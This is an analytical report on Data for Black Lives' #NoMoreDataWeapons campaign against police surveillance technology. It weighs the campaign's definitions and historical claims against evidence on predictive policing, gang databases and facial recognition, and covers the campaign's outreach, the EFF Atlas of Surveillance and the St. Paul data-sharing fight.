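# Data for Black Lives' #NoMoreDataWeapons campaign against data-driven policing

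## What the campaign is and what it calls a data weapon

#NoMoreDataWeapons is a campaign against the technology that US police use to watch, identify and track people. Data for Black Lives (D4BL), a US nonprofit, launched it on 25 February 2021. Its targets include software that forecasts crime, police lists of alleged gang members, facial recognition and the monitoring of social media. D4BL calls all of these "data weapons" and wants a world without them, whatever rules or safeguards come attached.

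Yeshimabeit Milner founded D4BL in 2017, and it began with a conference of 400 people at the MIT Media Lab. The JFK Library's *Yeshimabeit Milner* (2021) names Lucas Mason-Brown as co-founder. In *Interview with Yeshi Milner (Data for Black Lives)* (Hopkinson, 2024), Milner said that government agencies were then adopting facial recognition and other automated systems while scientists and community organizers worked separately, and that she wanted to bring the two groups together. She had come to data as an organizer. After a Miami school district sent SWAT teams (heavily armed police units) to a student protest, she joined a group that surveyed more than 600 young people about suspensions, arrests and police brutality in schools. D4BL states on its website that its mission is to use data for social change and not as "a weapon of political oppression". So D4BL has never opposed collecting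 data as such, which affects what it means by abolition.

### From Amazon to "Abolish Big Data"

D4BL addressed policing from its first conference, which had a session on policing and sentencing by algorithm. On 31 May 2018 it released a video objecting to one product, the facial recognition software Amazon was selling to police, and vowed not to let the company "fuel the incarceration machine".

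On 10 January 2019, at its second conference, D4BL issued a far broader call, "Abolish Big Data". Abolition means ending an institution or practice and replacing it, rather than regulating it. Data for Black Lives' *Abolish Big Data* starts from the rejection of prisons as the answer to social problems and describes abolition as a process of "chipping away at oppressive institutions rather than helping them live longer". D4BL uses "big data" mainly to mean a whole outlook on how institutions make decisions and who gets to make them, and only secondarily to mean large datasets. According to the summary of a talk by Milner in *Abolish Big Data*, abolishing it would mean putting data in the hands of the people who need it most. D4BL wants to end concentrated control of data while keeping the data. A panel at the same conference named several of the later campaign's targets, including facial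 recognition, gang databases and social media surveillance.

Milner told Mozilla's Internet Health Report (2022) that the campaign grew out of conversations with Samuel Sinyangwe, a data scientist who researches police violence, and discussions in D4BL's hubs, its local chapters, about defunding the police. Alongside defunding, she wanted a narrower demand that police departments scale back on "expensive, useless, and highly harmful technologies".

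### The launch post

The campaign's founding text is Watkins's (2021) post *Introducing #NoMoreDataWeapons*. Watkins credits Milner with the term "data weapon" and defines it as "any technological tool used to surveil, police and criminalize Black and Brown communities". He calls such tools "force multipliers", a military term for anything that lets a force of a given size do more. He argues that policing already falls hardest on Black people and that these tools extend it by letting police punish more people, restrict where Black people go, and turn Black neighborhoods into heavily patrolled zones that resemble prisons. He offers no measurements to support this empirical claim, such as stops or arrests before and after a department bought a tool.

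Watkins makes three demands: stop investing in data weapons, stop building new ones, and stop disguising them as legitimate and neutral. He also asks people to call the tools data weapons explicitly and in public, so the name is part of the strategy. He doesn't tie any of the demands to a specific bill, deadline or agency.

D4BL set four goals for the campaign: to teach the public what data weapons are and how to organize against them; to shift the national narrative by documenting the stories of Black people whom the tools directly affect; to build a dataset of the surveillance technology used in each US location; and to support local campaigns for policy change. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was helping to collect the data.

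Watkins lists 16 targets in four categories, as examples and not as a full inventory:

| Category | Target | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Modeling and recognition | Predictive policing | Software that uses past records to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved in it |
| | Body-worn cameras | Cameras on officers' uniforms that record encounters with the public |
| | Facial recognition and other biometrics | Software that identifies people by face, voice, iris or body marks |
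| | X-ray vans | Vans with scanners that see into vehicles, homes and buildings |
| Geolocation | Automatic license plate readers | Systems that log plates, locations and photographs, from which police can trace a person's travel |
| | Cell-site simulators ("Stingrays") | Devices that imitate a cell tower to track phones and capture their data |
| | Electronic monitoring | Ankle shackles and other trackers, usually for people on conditional release |
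| | Drones | Unmanned aircraft that film large areas and crowds |
| Real-time collaboration between agencies | Domain awareness systems and real-time crime centers | Networks that pool cameras, sensors and databases for officers |
| | Fusion centers | Offices where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence |
| | Urban Shield | A police training program for emergencies and terrorism |
| | Data shared across public agencies | Benefit and child-welfare records that reach the police |
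| Data vendors and databases | DNA databases | Stored profiles that police search for suspects, including by way of family trees |
| | Gang databases | Police lists of people labeled as gang members or associates, often without any conviction |
| | Social media monitoring | Police collection of information from social media, with software or undercover accounts |
| | Social vigilante networks | Products with which civilians watch for and report anything they feel is a threat |

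Watkins's examples of data weapons extend beyond policing to FICO credit scores, medical risk calculators that adjust for race, and advertising algorithms that show rental housing to Black people and homes for sale to white people. He limits the campaign to policing "for now". But a credit score does not police or criminalize anyone in the ordinary sense of those words, so his post uses the term more broadly than it defines it, to cover more or less any data system that harms Black people. Data for Black Lives' *D4BL III*, the program of a 2024 conference session, later ties the term to advances in AI and to militarization in the United States and worldwide.

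### The historical argument

Watkins presents tools such as police databases and facial recognition as the latest stage of a practice much older than computers. He begins with the slave trade and slavery, when those in control constantly gathered information about enslaved people to prevent escapes, collective action and uprisings. During Reconstruction, after the Civil War, the Black Codes punished Black people's everyday activities and kept them from political and economic independence. Watkins also includes the account books of this era, in which white landowners calculated what each sharecropper owed. The debt held many sharecroppers in something close to slavery. Jim Crow laws then replaced the Codes and made segregation law. In the 1950s, Mississippi set up its State Sovereignty Commission to spy on Black leaders and communities and disrupt civil rights work. In the same period, the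 FBI began its Counterintelligence Program (COINTELPRO), which led to the surveillance, intimidation and discrediting of Black activists, organizers and musicians.

These episodes differ in kind. Under the Sovereignty Commission and COINTELPRO, officials watched particular people because of their politics. That was surveillance in the strict sense, and it is the closest precedent for police who monitor protesters online. The Black Codes and Jim Crow were bodies of law, so they belong in the sequence only if what the episodes share is the purpose of controlling Black people rather than a technique. Read that way, the history gives good reason for suspicion when police acquire a new means of watching people, but it cannot show what a particular piece of software does today.

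Scholars do support the general claim. *Golden Age of Racial Surveillance*, from a volume on race and surveillance, describes how racially dominant groups have used surveillance throughout modern history to direct others, most often for exploitation and profit. In *Digitize and Punish*, which Watkins recommends, Jefferson (2020) supplies a mechanism that the post lacks. Once criminal records went into databases and onto the internet, they became almost impossible to hide, and they now restrict access to jobs, housing, education and credit. In this sense, Jefferson argues, the authorities use computer code to continue the work of the Black Codes. Milner had gone further in a 2020 talk, whose abstract (Data for Black Lives, *Data Intersections 2020*, 2020) calls algorithms and other data technologies the "engines" that helped turn chattel slavery into the modern prison system. That is a claim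 about causes, which is much harder to establish than a resemblance.

The best-known criticism of this style of argument addresses a related argument, the comparison of mass incarceration with Jim Crow. Forman (2012), in *Racial Critiques of Mass Incarceration*, credits the comparison with drawing attention to real injustices but objects that it gives an incomplete account of the origins of mass incarceration, leaves out Black people's own views on crime and punishment, and neglects violent crime. Forman wrote nine years before the campaign and not about surveillance, but his second objection seems to apply here too. Watkins describes policing only as something done to Black communities and does not mention Black residents who want more of it.

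### Where the two figures come from

Watkins supports the history by saying that criminal history databases hold over 100 million names and that in some cities they include 80% of the Black male population. His footnote cites the publisher's web page for Jefferson's *Digitize and Punish*. The book description there includes both figures, but it attributes only the first to a source, the US Bureau of Justice Statistics.

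The first number fits the *Survey of State Criminal History Information Systems*, which the Bureau funds, though the results are not official Bureau statistics. The 2014 edition (Groggins and Debacco, 2015) counted 105.6 million people in state files. The 2018 edition (Office of Justice Programs, 2020), published three months before the launch post, counted 112.5 million, and the 2022 edition (Goggins and DeBacco, 2024) counted 116.4 million as of the end of that year. Goggins and DeBacco warn that a person with records in two states can be counted twice and that some of the people on file have died, so the number of living people with a record is lower than the total, but unknown.

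These files cover people of every race. They list arrests and, where a state has recorded them, the outcomes. In 2022, an average of 73% of arrests had an outcome on file. The files do not contain intelligence or investigative data, so the 100 million would not include a name in a gang database or a log from a license plate reader. Criminal history files are also not among the campaign's 16 targets. The figure roughly indicates how many Americans have an arrest on record, but it is a poor measure of how far data weapons reach.

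The 80% figure is less well supported. Alexander's *The New Jim Crow* (2010) contains an earlier, very similar claim that "as many as 80 percent" of young African American men in major cities hit hard by the drug war have criminal records. Its source for the claim is a 2002 report on Chicago, Illinois, and the nation that Paul Street wrote for the Chicago Urban League. Nothing confirms that Jefferson's number has the same origin. If it does, it was almost twenty years old when D4BL repeated it, and it had lost the qualifiers "young" and "as many as".

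### Does the definition hold up?

A web search found no scholarly use of "data weapon" in D4BL's sense and no published criticism of it. This is weak evidence that none exists, but without such sources, the best test of the definition is the post's own list.

D4BL classes a tool by what people do with it and to whom. This is reasonable because the same plate reader can open a parking garage or map somebody's visits to a mosque. But the word "criminalize" in the definition creates a problem. If a city council wants to know whether forecasting software leads police to treat innocent people as suspects, calling the software a data weapon assumes the answer. A weaker reading would cover any technology police use on Black and Brown communities, but that would include patrol cars and radios, so the label would not indicate harm. On the stronger reading, somebody has to show separately that each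 of the 16 items is used to criminalize people. In her 2022 interview with the Internet Health Report, Milner dropped "police" from the definition and kept "surveil and criminalize", which suggests the stronger reading.

The term "force multipliers" also seems to conflict with Milner's "useless". The two are consistent if "useless" means useless for safety, since software that forecasts crime badly can still send more officers to a neighborhood. That version of the claim is at least testable, because it predicts more stops and arrests with no matching fall in crime.

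Body-worn cameras fit awkwardly on the list. Many police reformers wanted them as a check on officers, and Watkins describes them only as small cameras that record encounters with the public, a description their supporters would accept. Jefferson adds that revenue at Taser International, which makes the cameras, grew by nearly 75% within a quarter of the launch of a federal body-camera program. This shows who profited from the reform, but not whether the footage restrained officers or mostly helped to prosecute the people they filmed. Urban Shield fits even less well, since Watkins describes it as a "militaristic" training program and mentions no data tool in it.

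D4BL answers that the tools are parts of one system and "do not operate in isolation". Milner describes real-time crime centers and fusion centers as the places where the technologies converge. On this view, a body camera belongs on the list because police can run its footage through face matching (a link that Watkins does not spell out), and Urban Shield belongs there because it trains local police to act together with federal authorities. The answer is partly convincing, because a council that approves purchases one at a time can easily miss what they do in combination. But if being part of the system is enough to put a tool on the list, no evidence about that tool alone could remove it.

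The same reasoning explains why the campaign's demands include no accuracy standards or audits. D4BL would still consider face matching a data weapon if it made equally few mistakes with every race, and possibly a more effective one. "We cannot replace one tool of oppression with another," Watkins writes. Jefferson's book takes a similar view. Kārkliņa (2021), in *Review of Digitize and Punish*, places it within the movement to abolish police and prisons and finds its criticism aimed as much at the social conditions that made digital surveillance desirable as at the technology.

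Milner distinguishes a legitimate use of data from a weapon by who asks for it. She told the Internet Health Report that collecting data makes sense when people in a community have identified a problem that data can help them with. Her example is a 2013 campaign she worked on in Miami, which surveyed mothers about their treatment in local hospitals, turned the answers into a scorecard and, by her account, got a hospital to change its policies. The test works well for that case, but its implications are less clear in a neighborhood where Black residents disagree about the police, with some asking for cameras on their street and others wanting them removed.

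## How predictive policing, gang databases and facial recognition work, and what studies found

Whether police use a tool to criminalize people is partly a question of fact. The evidence on predictive policing comes from experiments, simulations and a court case, while the evidence on gang databases comes mostly from official audits. The dispute over facial recognition is about both errors in individual cases and surveillance itself.

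### Forecasting places

Place-based predictive policing starts from police records of what crimes happened, where and when. The software divides a city into small squares, scores each one for the coming shift and marks the highest scores as boxes on a patrol map. Officers visit the boxes when they have time between calls. PredPol, long the best-known product, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its estimate of the crime rate in an area at time *t*:

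λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

μ is the area's background rate, and each tᵢ is the time of an earlier recorded crime there. θ sets how much one crime raises the risk of another, and ω sets how fast the added risk fades. The formula does not include race. The problem arises because it also leaves out crimes that nobody recorded.

Suppose two neighborhoods have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 offenses in the first and 40 in the second because they used to patrol the first more heavily. Each week the department sends all its extra patrols to the neighborhood with more records, and they find 10 offenses there. After one week the first neighborhood has 70 of 110 recorded offenses, or 64%. After two weeks it has 80 of 120, or 67%, and after a year 580 of 620, or 94%. Patrols would have found just as much in the second neighborhood had they been sent there. If the department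 instead divided its patrols in proportion to the records, the first neighborhood's share of recorded offenses would stay at 60%, even though only half the crime happens there.

Ensign and colleagues proved a related result for a model in which one officer chooses between two areas each day, with odds set by the crimes recorded in each so far. If the chance of finding a crime is 10% in one area and 11% in the other, and only the officer's own discoveries are recorded, the officer eventually goes to the second area every time. Residents' reports weaken this effect because people report crimes whether or not police are nearby. If those reports carry a tenth of the weight in the data, the second area ends up with about 62% of the patrols, though it has 52% of the crime. If they carry half the weight, it gets 54%. The feedback loop is therefore strongest for offenses that police mostly discover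 themselves. The paper also gives a way to correct the inputs that removes the loop.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drugs because a national health survey estimates drug use independently of police. Combining the survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics, they estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them. They then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents for policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents. When they assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data, the forecasts concentrated further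 on the same places.

No officer ever followed these forecasts, and the 20% was an assumption. PredPol also objected, in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it does not forecast drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered a similar objection by saying that the Oakland data were a version of the department's crime reports. That addresses the complaint that she had used arrests, but not the one about drugs, because drug buyers, unlike burglary victims, usually have no reason to call the police.

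Relying on victims' reports can also skew predictions. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá, Colombia, in which the software predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported less, regardless of the actual crime rate. The campaign's account of data weapons does not cover errors that leave districts neglected.

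### What happened when police used the forecasts

The best field evidence comes from a randomized trial in Los Angeles, which *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyzed for racial bias. Three police divisions took part at various times between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet on a side. A random draw decided whether the boxes came from the algorithm or a police analyst, and the officers did not know which.

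The racial makeup of arrests did not differ detectably between days when the algorithm chose the patrol boxes and days when analysts did (p = 0.70). Total arrests in the divisions stayed level or fell slightly on the algorithm's days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, but those boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third. At average patrol time, crime fell 7.4% with the algorithm and 3.5% with the analysts, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

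This is evidence against the idea that forecasts bring more arrests and no less crime, but its scope is limited. The trial compared forecasts with human analysts, so if both sent police to the same over-patrolled streets, it would show no difference. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with. They also counted only arrests, which made up about 1.6% of the department's contacts with the public, so they would have missed a rise in stops and searches. Semsar and colleagues note that the trial did not examine the feedback that builds up over long use. Brantingham and colleagues disclose in the published version that two of the three authors co-founded PredPol.

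Data from ordinary use are less favorable to PredPol. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analyzed more than 5.9 million of the company's predictions, which reporters had found on an unsecured server. Neighborhoods with few predictions tended to be whiter and better off, and many went years without one. The effect on policing is harder to see. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) reports that, in data from 11 departments, arrest rates in the targeted places were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day.

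The same article measures the accuracy of predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. A patrol might have deterred a predicted crime, so the reporters removed every prediction whose location an officer had visited during the predicted shift, for any reason. That left 23,631 predictions. They counted a prediction as successful if someone later reported a crime of the predicted type, in the predicted place, during the predicted shift.

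| Predicted crime | Predictions | Reported crimes | Crimes predicted | Share of predictions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 139 | 20 | 0.6% |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 116 | 8 | 0.1% |

The success rates could never have been high, because the software issued 80 predictions a day in a city with about one reported crime a day of the relevant types. Even if it had anticipated every crime, only around 1.4% of its predictions would have been correct, unless several covered the same crime. A more telling measure is the share of these crimes it anticipated, which was 10% (34 of 336). The Markup judged this slightly better than throwing darts at a map. The software was closer to "useless" than to a "force multiplier" in Plainfield, where police said they had rarely if ever used the predictions to direct patrols.

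Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of predictive policing and hot spots policing in Baltimore. Hot spots policing is the older practice of sending officers to mapped clusters of past crime. Both produced biased patrols through feedback. The predictive systems were fairer and more accurate in the short term, but their bias grew faster, so they could end up worse. In some runs, the bias was toward over-policing white neighborhoods. Banning prediction software but keeping hot spots policing would therefore not remove the bias. D4BL could accept this conclusion, since it objects to the wider system.

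PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving its customers to a similar product. The Markup's account does not connect these events to D4BL. In *Fighting Pre-Crime?*, a commentary from early 2026, Spitler reports that police around the world are still buying predictive tools.

### Forecasting people: Pasco County

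Person-based systems score individuals. Chicago's police had a "heat list" of about 400 people whom an analysis of arrests and locations had linked to possible future violence. Lum and Isaac describe how a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man on the list with no violent record, in 2013 to warn him against committing crimes. According to the PASCO Coalition (2022), an alliance formed to fight a similar program in Florida, researchers who evaluated the Chicago program found that people on the list were no more likely to be involved in crime than a control group.

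The sheriff's office in Pasco County, near Tampa, ran that program. Using the office's manual, the PASCO Coalition (2021) showed that the office scored schoolchildren on 16 criteria, including grades, attendance, discipline and histories of abuse or neglect. It classed students with a grade average below 2.0 as "off-track". A history of abuse raised a child's score, which made the child more likely to be put on a list for police attention. In the manual, the office also used Watkins's military phrase, describing its ties with hospitals and mental health providers as "a force multiplier".

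A separate list covered "prolific offenders", many of them under 18. Deputies visited these people and their families without suspecting them of any particular crime. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) cites more than 12,500 such preemptive visits since 2015. After police arrested one 15-year-old for stealing bicycles, they came to his home 21 times in about five months. Another teenager's mother received a $2,500 fine for keeping chickens. Wilson (2024) reports in *Case Closed* that one deputy wrote in an email, "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison". The visits themselves created the feedback here, because deputies who keep returning to a house will find something to cite.

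The evidence on race is more contested. *An Assessment of the Pasco County Sheriff's Office's Focused Deterrence Strategy* (Taniguchi and Hoogesteyn, 2022) reviewed one of the office's programs at the request of the US Justice Department. The PASCO Coalition (2023) quotes figures from the review showing that Black people were 8.5% of the county's population but 16.4% of its list of violent offenders and 10.7% of its narcotics list. Hispanic residents were a little over 16% of the population but more than 21% of each list. The review still found no "identifiable disproportionate impact on people of color", a conclusion that Disability Rights Florida, a coalition member, disputes. Comparing the lists with population alone cannot settle this, because it does not show whether equally active offenders of different races were equally likely to be listed.

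Four residents, represented by the public interest law firm Institute for Justice, sued the sheriff on 10 March 2021, two weeks after D4BL launched its campaign. The judge dismissed their equal protection claim in 2022, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*, but the rest of the case continued. The sheriff settled in December 2024. He paid $105,000, admitted that the visits to the plaintiffs had violated their First, Fourth and Fourteenth Amendment rights, and promised never to revive the program. In Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit* (2024), his office called the settlement "strictly a financial decision" and said a court had found its written policies constitutional. The case is strong evidence that a list can lead to harassment, but it did not establish racial discrimination, and the settlement binds only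 one sheriff's office.

Credit for the outcome belongs first to the plaintiffs, the Institute for Justice and the *Tampa Bay Times*, which exposed the program in September 2020. The PASCO Coalition campaigned alongside them. The 15 signatories of its May 2021 letter to the school district included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, D4BL's partner in collecting data, but not D4BL. The coalition later grew to more than 30 organizations. Neither Wilson nor Reason credits D4BL with any part in the settlement. A later agreement between the Justice Department and the Pasco schools dealt with discrimination against students with disabilities. The coalition concedes in SPLC's *P.A.S.C.O. Coalition Responds to Settlement Agreement* that this agreement did not directly address the sheriff's program.

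### Gang databases

Pasco's sheriff also keeps a gang list, which covers 133 gangs with 2,046 members and associates, according to a Bureau of Justice Assistance grant description (2024). The description presents identifying gangs as a step toward dismantling them and reducing violence. This is the usual argument for a gang database, and it depends on police listing the right people.

New York's entry rules show how easily they can put in the wrong ones. Human Rights Watch (2020) and other groups set the rules out in a letter asking the inspector general for the city's police to audit the database. Officers can add a person who admits membership, in an interview or on social media, or whom two "independent and reliable" sources identify. They can also add anyone who meets two of six indicators:

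- presence at a known gang location
- association with known gang members
- possession of gang-related documents
- social media posts with known members and gang paraphernalia
- gang tattoos or scars
- frequent use of gang colors and hand signs

A teenager who lives in a building that police consider a gang location, and whose cousin is a gang member, could meet two of these criteria by going home. The rules don't require a person to have committed a crime. Police do not notify the people they list, and those people have no way to challenge the entry. One man learned during a traffic stop that the database listed him as a Crip, though he had been associated with the rival Bloods, 15 years earlier.

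In 2019 the New York police counted 18,084 people in the database, including nearly 500 minors, some as young as 13. A law professor's records request had produced a figure of 42,334 for February 2018, and nobody has explained the gap. By the department's numbers, 66% of those listed were Black and 31.7% Latino, in a city that was 24.3% Black and 29.2% Latino. Police answered that this reflects whom gangs recruit. The percentages alone are not enough to refute that, but the coalition pointed out, and the police confirmed, that the database left out the Proud Boys, a far-right group with a record of violence.

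Official audits of gang databases elsewhere found errors that do not depend on any view about who joins gangs. According to Human Rights Watch, Chicago's inspector general reported false data, racial bias and sharing with more than 500 outside agencies, including immigration authorities. In California, where people do have a right to know they are listed and to ask for removal, only 24 people got their names removed in the two years to October 2019. The state's attorney general restricted the Los Angeles police's use of the statewide database after an audit found that officers had entered false information. Chicago's police decided to scrap their database but planned a replacement, and Portland, Oregon, announced in 2017 that it was deleting its own. The #NoMoreDataWeapons campaign cannot have caused these decisions, because they all came before it.

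In April 2023, New York's inspector general published a review that recommended tighter rules for the city's gang database but did not call for ending it. That September, Chicago's civilian police oversight commission voted to end its city's database permanently.

### Facial recognition

Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. One-to-one matching checks a claimed identity, for example by comparing a traveler's face with their passport photograph. In one-to-many matching, police submit an image of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and the software searches a database for the closest faces. An investigator then picks a candidate to pursue.

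The same error rate has very different results in the two uses. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons. At a passport gate, that is a rare nuisance. A search of 10 million photographs returns about 100 strangers, and if the person in the image is not in the database, every match is wrong. The next step in an investigation may not catch the mistake, because the software has picked out somebody who looks like the suspect, and an eyewitness who sees that person's photograph may well make the same error.

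When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 facial recognition algorithms in 2019, false matches in one-to-one comparisons were often 10 to 100 times more common for Black and Asian faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The results are seven years old and do not describe what police use now, but they explain why critics have focused on race.

A Fort Myers man and the Florida branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) are suing the city of Jacksonville Beach over his arrest (Waagmeester, 2026, *Pinellas County Sheriff's Office named in lawsuit after department used AI*). The ACLU blames a "faulty facial recognition match" made in 2023, eight months before the arrest (Waagmeester, 2026, *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect*). If these allegations are right, police had months to check the match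 against other evidence. The complaint, as reported, is that police relied too heavily on the software, and a court could agree with that without banning the searches.

The argument for facial recognition is that a search can identify someone in an image when investigators have no other lead. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to count the crimes police would not have solved without it, rather than the searches that led to an arrest.

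Better algorithms would mean fewer arrests like the one alleged in Florida, but they would not protect people who expect to be anonymous at a protest, a clinic or a mosque and whom the software correctly identifies. Requiring a warrant, or allowing searches only for serious crimes, would address part of this objection without a ban. These limits would not satisfy D4BL, which doubts that the police would use even a restricted tool fairly, and testing the software cannot resolve that doubt.

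## Public education, surveillance data and local chapters

Most of what Data for Black Lives (D4BL) has published under the campaign's name is intended to educate. Its campaign page, *No More Data Weapons*, collects 32 videos, talks, posts and news items. Eighteen date from before the campaign's launch, including some from D4BL's first conference in 2017.

### Videos and talks

D4BL released the first four episodes of "Crash Course", a series for beginners, in January 2021, a month before the campaign launched. *What Even IS an Algorithm?* starts from the premise that algorithms shape people's lives although most people don't know exactly what one is. The facial recognition episode moves from unlocking a phone to police identifying faces in pictures. Another covers what "abolish the police" and "abolish big data" mean, since both phrases had become common over the previous year. *What is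 PREDICTIVE POLICING?* introduces its subject through the film *Minority Report*. A fifth episode, released on 9 May 2021, opened a second season by presenting the campaign and its three demands. D4BL's website lists no later episodes, and a web search found no view counts for the series.

Milner told Hopkinson that she often has to avoid even the words "algorithm" and "AI", because many people never got the mathematics education needed to understand them. She also said that some people believe predictive policing works and want it to protect against terrorism and unrest. Explaining the technology will not change their minds, because they would need evidence about whether it reduces crime, and that evidence is mixed.

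Milner took the campaign to specialists as well. In March 2021 she gave a keynote at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. She asked the researchers to go beyond those aims and demand "justice, power and self-determination", which fits the campaign's refusal to settle for fairer police software. In 2024 she spoke in New York on data activism and discussed the campaign on a technology podcast. She was also due to speak at an Ohio State law journal's symposium on 22 March about harmful uses of AI in criminal justice. Data for Black Lives lists only the advance notice of that talk.

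The campaign had its own session at D4BL's third conference, in Miami in November 2024. Samuel Sinyangwe, whose conversations with Milner had helped start the campaign, moderated a panel with Kyle Bibby, Ivey Dyson, Phil McHarris and Vivian Azalia. D4BL argued in the session description that police use Black gatherings, "from the protest to the block party to the polls", as testing grounds for new surveillance tools. D4BL livestreamed the panel but published no audience figures or plans for action on the session's page.

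### The dataset and the Atlas of Surveillance

D4BL worked with EFF on the police technology dataset it had promised at the launch. EFF reported in March 2021 that Taylor Johnson, a student at the University of Nevada, Reno, was building datasets on Atlanta, Detroit and Pittsburgh with the two organizations. In its review of the year, EFF (2021) said the joint work raised awareness in regions "with large Black populations and a history of over-policing". In late 2022, EFF credited its interns with helping to make the partnership possible.

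D4BL does not seem to have published the result. In June 2026 its website listed four datasets, none of them on police technology. Three were on COVID-19, from the spring of 2020, and the fourth was a 2018 catalog of data about underserved communities. The research on the three cities may have gone into EFF's own database, the Atlas of Surveillance, but nothing confirms this. EFF names Johnson in the Atlas credits, but not D4BL. An older, longer version of the credits, in which EFF thanked outside groups for contributing datasets, also omits D4BL.

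EFF and the University of Nevada, Reno, launched the Atlas in July 2020, seven months before D4BL announced the campaign. According to EFF's *Methodology*, each volunteer is assigned one technology in one place, such as body-worn cameras in Tulsa, and spends 20 to 30 minutes searching news articles, press releases and meeting minutes. Several interns and EFF staff then check the entry. EFF also imports datasets compiled by journalists, nonprofits and government agencies. The Atlas had about 5,000 entries when it opened, more than 8,100 by the end of 2021 and more than 15,000 by August 2026. Those entries cover over 6,000 jurisdictions, and the United States has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies.

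A resident who wants to know what the local police have bought can get much of what D4BL promised from the Atlas. EFF warns that the Atlas is not a complete inventory and that a department may have dropped a tool without any reporter noticing. EFF's list of the main technologies in the Atlas includes six of the campaign's 16 targets, among them drones, plate readers and predictive policing, but not gang databases or social media monitoring.

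An entry also shows only that a department has a tool, not where officers use it or on whom. To test Watkins's claim that these tools multiply the policing of Black neighborhoods, researchers would have to combine the entries with purchase dates and records of stops and arrests. A dataset on three cities with large Black populations would have been a sensible start.

### The hubs

Data for Black Lives (D4BL) set up its hubs to organize locally and train people to use data where they live. It says it drew on a pilot in Washington, DC, when it supported chapters elsewhere. A 2019 profile by Ashoka, a network that supports social entrepreneurs, listed chapters in Seattle, Washington, New York, Chicago and the Twin Cities (Minneapolis and St. Paul), with a dozen more in preparation.

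Milner gave Hopkinson a somewhat different history. She called the work in the Twin Cities the first version of the hubs and said the program launched right before the pandemic lockdown. D4BL had planned an in-person meeting of the hubs' leaders and volunteers but had to move it online. The Washington-area hub held a virtual panel on COVID-19 disparities in June 2020 and later pursued police records on social media monitoring.

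According to Milner, D4BL took on a great many volunteers at once, and some came to meetings struggling with grief, addiction and self-harm. None of the organizers had the clinical training to help them. She concluded that volunteers needed longer and closer support, and D4BL decided to relaunch the hubs through a fellowship. Fellows would receive individual coaching and then lead a hub in their own community. D4BL announced its first fellows in August 2024, but its program page does not list the active hubs.

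### St. Paul: stopping a system before it started

Milner's example of D4BL's impact, which she called "the blueprint", is a fight in St. Paul, Minnesota, over data shared across public agencies. The fight ended two years before the campaign began, but such data sharing is now on the campaign's list of targets.

In the spring of 2018, the city, Ramsey County, the St. Paul schools and a neighboring school district approved a joint powers agreement to pool data and oversee it through a shared board. According to the Star Tribune's *Ramsey County's big data plans come under fire as profiling* (2019), they planned to send the data to the National Council on Crime and Delinquency, which would identify the factors that predicted success in school and involvement with the juvenile justice system. The agencies would then use the results to decide which children needed help. Opponents said the data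 could include students' contacts with police, suspensions and attendance, and their families' dealings with child protection.

The St. Paul project's data resembles the information that the Pasco County sheriff used to score schoolchildren, but the St. Paul officials wanted to use it to offer services before a family reached a crisis. County Attorney John Choi, whose office led the project, called connecting young people with such services a "moral imperative" and pointed to the wide gaps between white students and students of color.

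The opponents objected mainly that the agencies' records already reflected discrimination. Marika Pfefferkorn, one of the organizers, wrote in *When Data Is Misused* (Minnesota Women's Press) that in 2017 the state's human rights department had identified 43 school districts for discriminating against students of color in suspensions. A score based on suspensions would carry that discrimination forward, much as forecasts based on drug arrests send police back to the neighborhoods they already patrol.

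Pfefferkorn also asked why the agencies needed a prediction at all, when they could already send a case manager to a family they knew was struggling. At one of the organizers' meetings, a high school student whose family had gone through unstable housing 18 months earlier realized that the system would have rated her as higher risk without showing what she needed.

Laura LaBlanc, a local advocate, tried to get the St. Paul school board to delay its vote, then called other advocates. They formed the Coalition to Stop the Cradle to Prison Algorithm, which counted more than 20 organizations and 35 additional residents in its victory statement (2019). Its members held a webinar and an all-day summit and began writing a policy brief.

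By early January 2019 the mayor, the school superintendent and the chair of the county board had paused the project. The health official running the public listening sessions planned to recommend dropping the data work, because "predictive analytics do not get us where we want to go". On 28 January the leaders announced they were dissolving the agreement. Star Tribune's *St. Paul area leaders nix data-sharing agreement* (2019) quotes Mayor Melvin Carter telling the critics, "we have listened and we have heard you".

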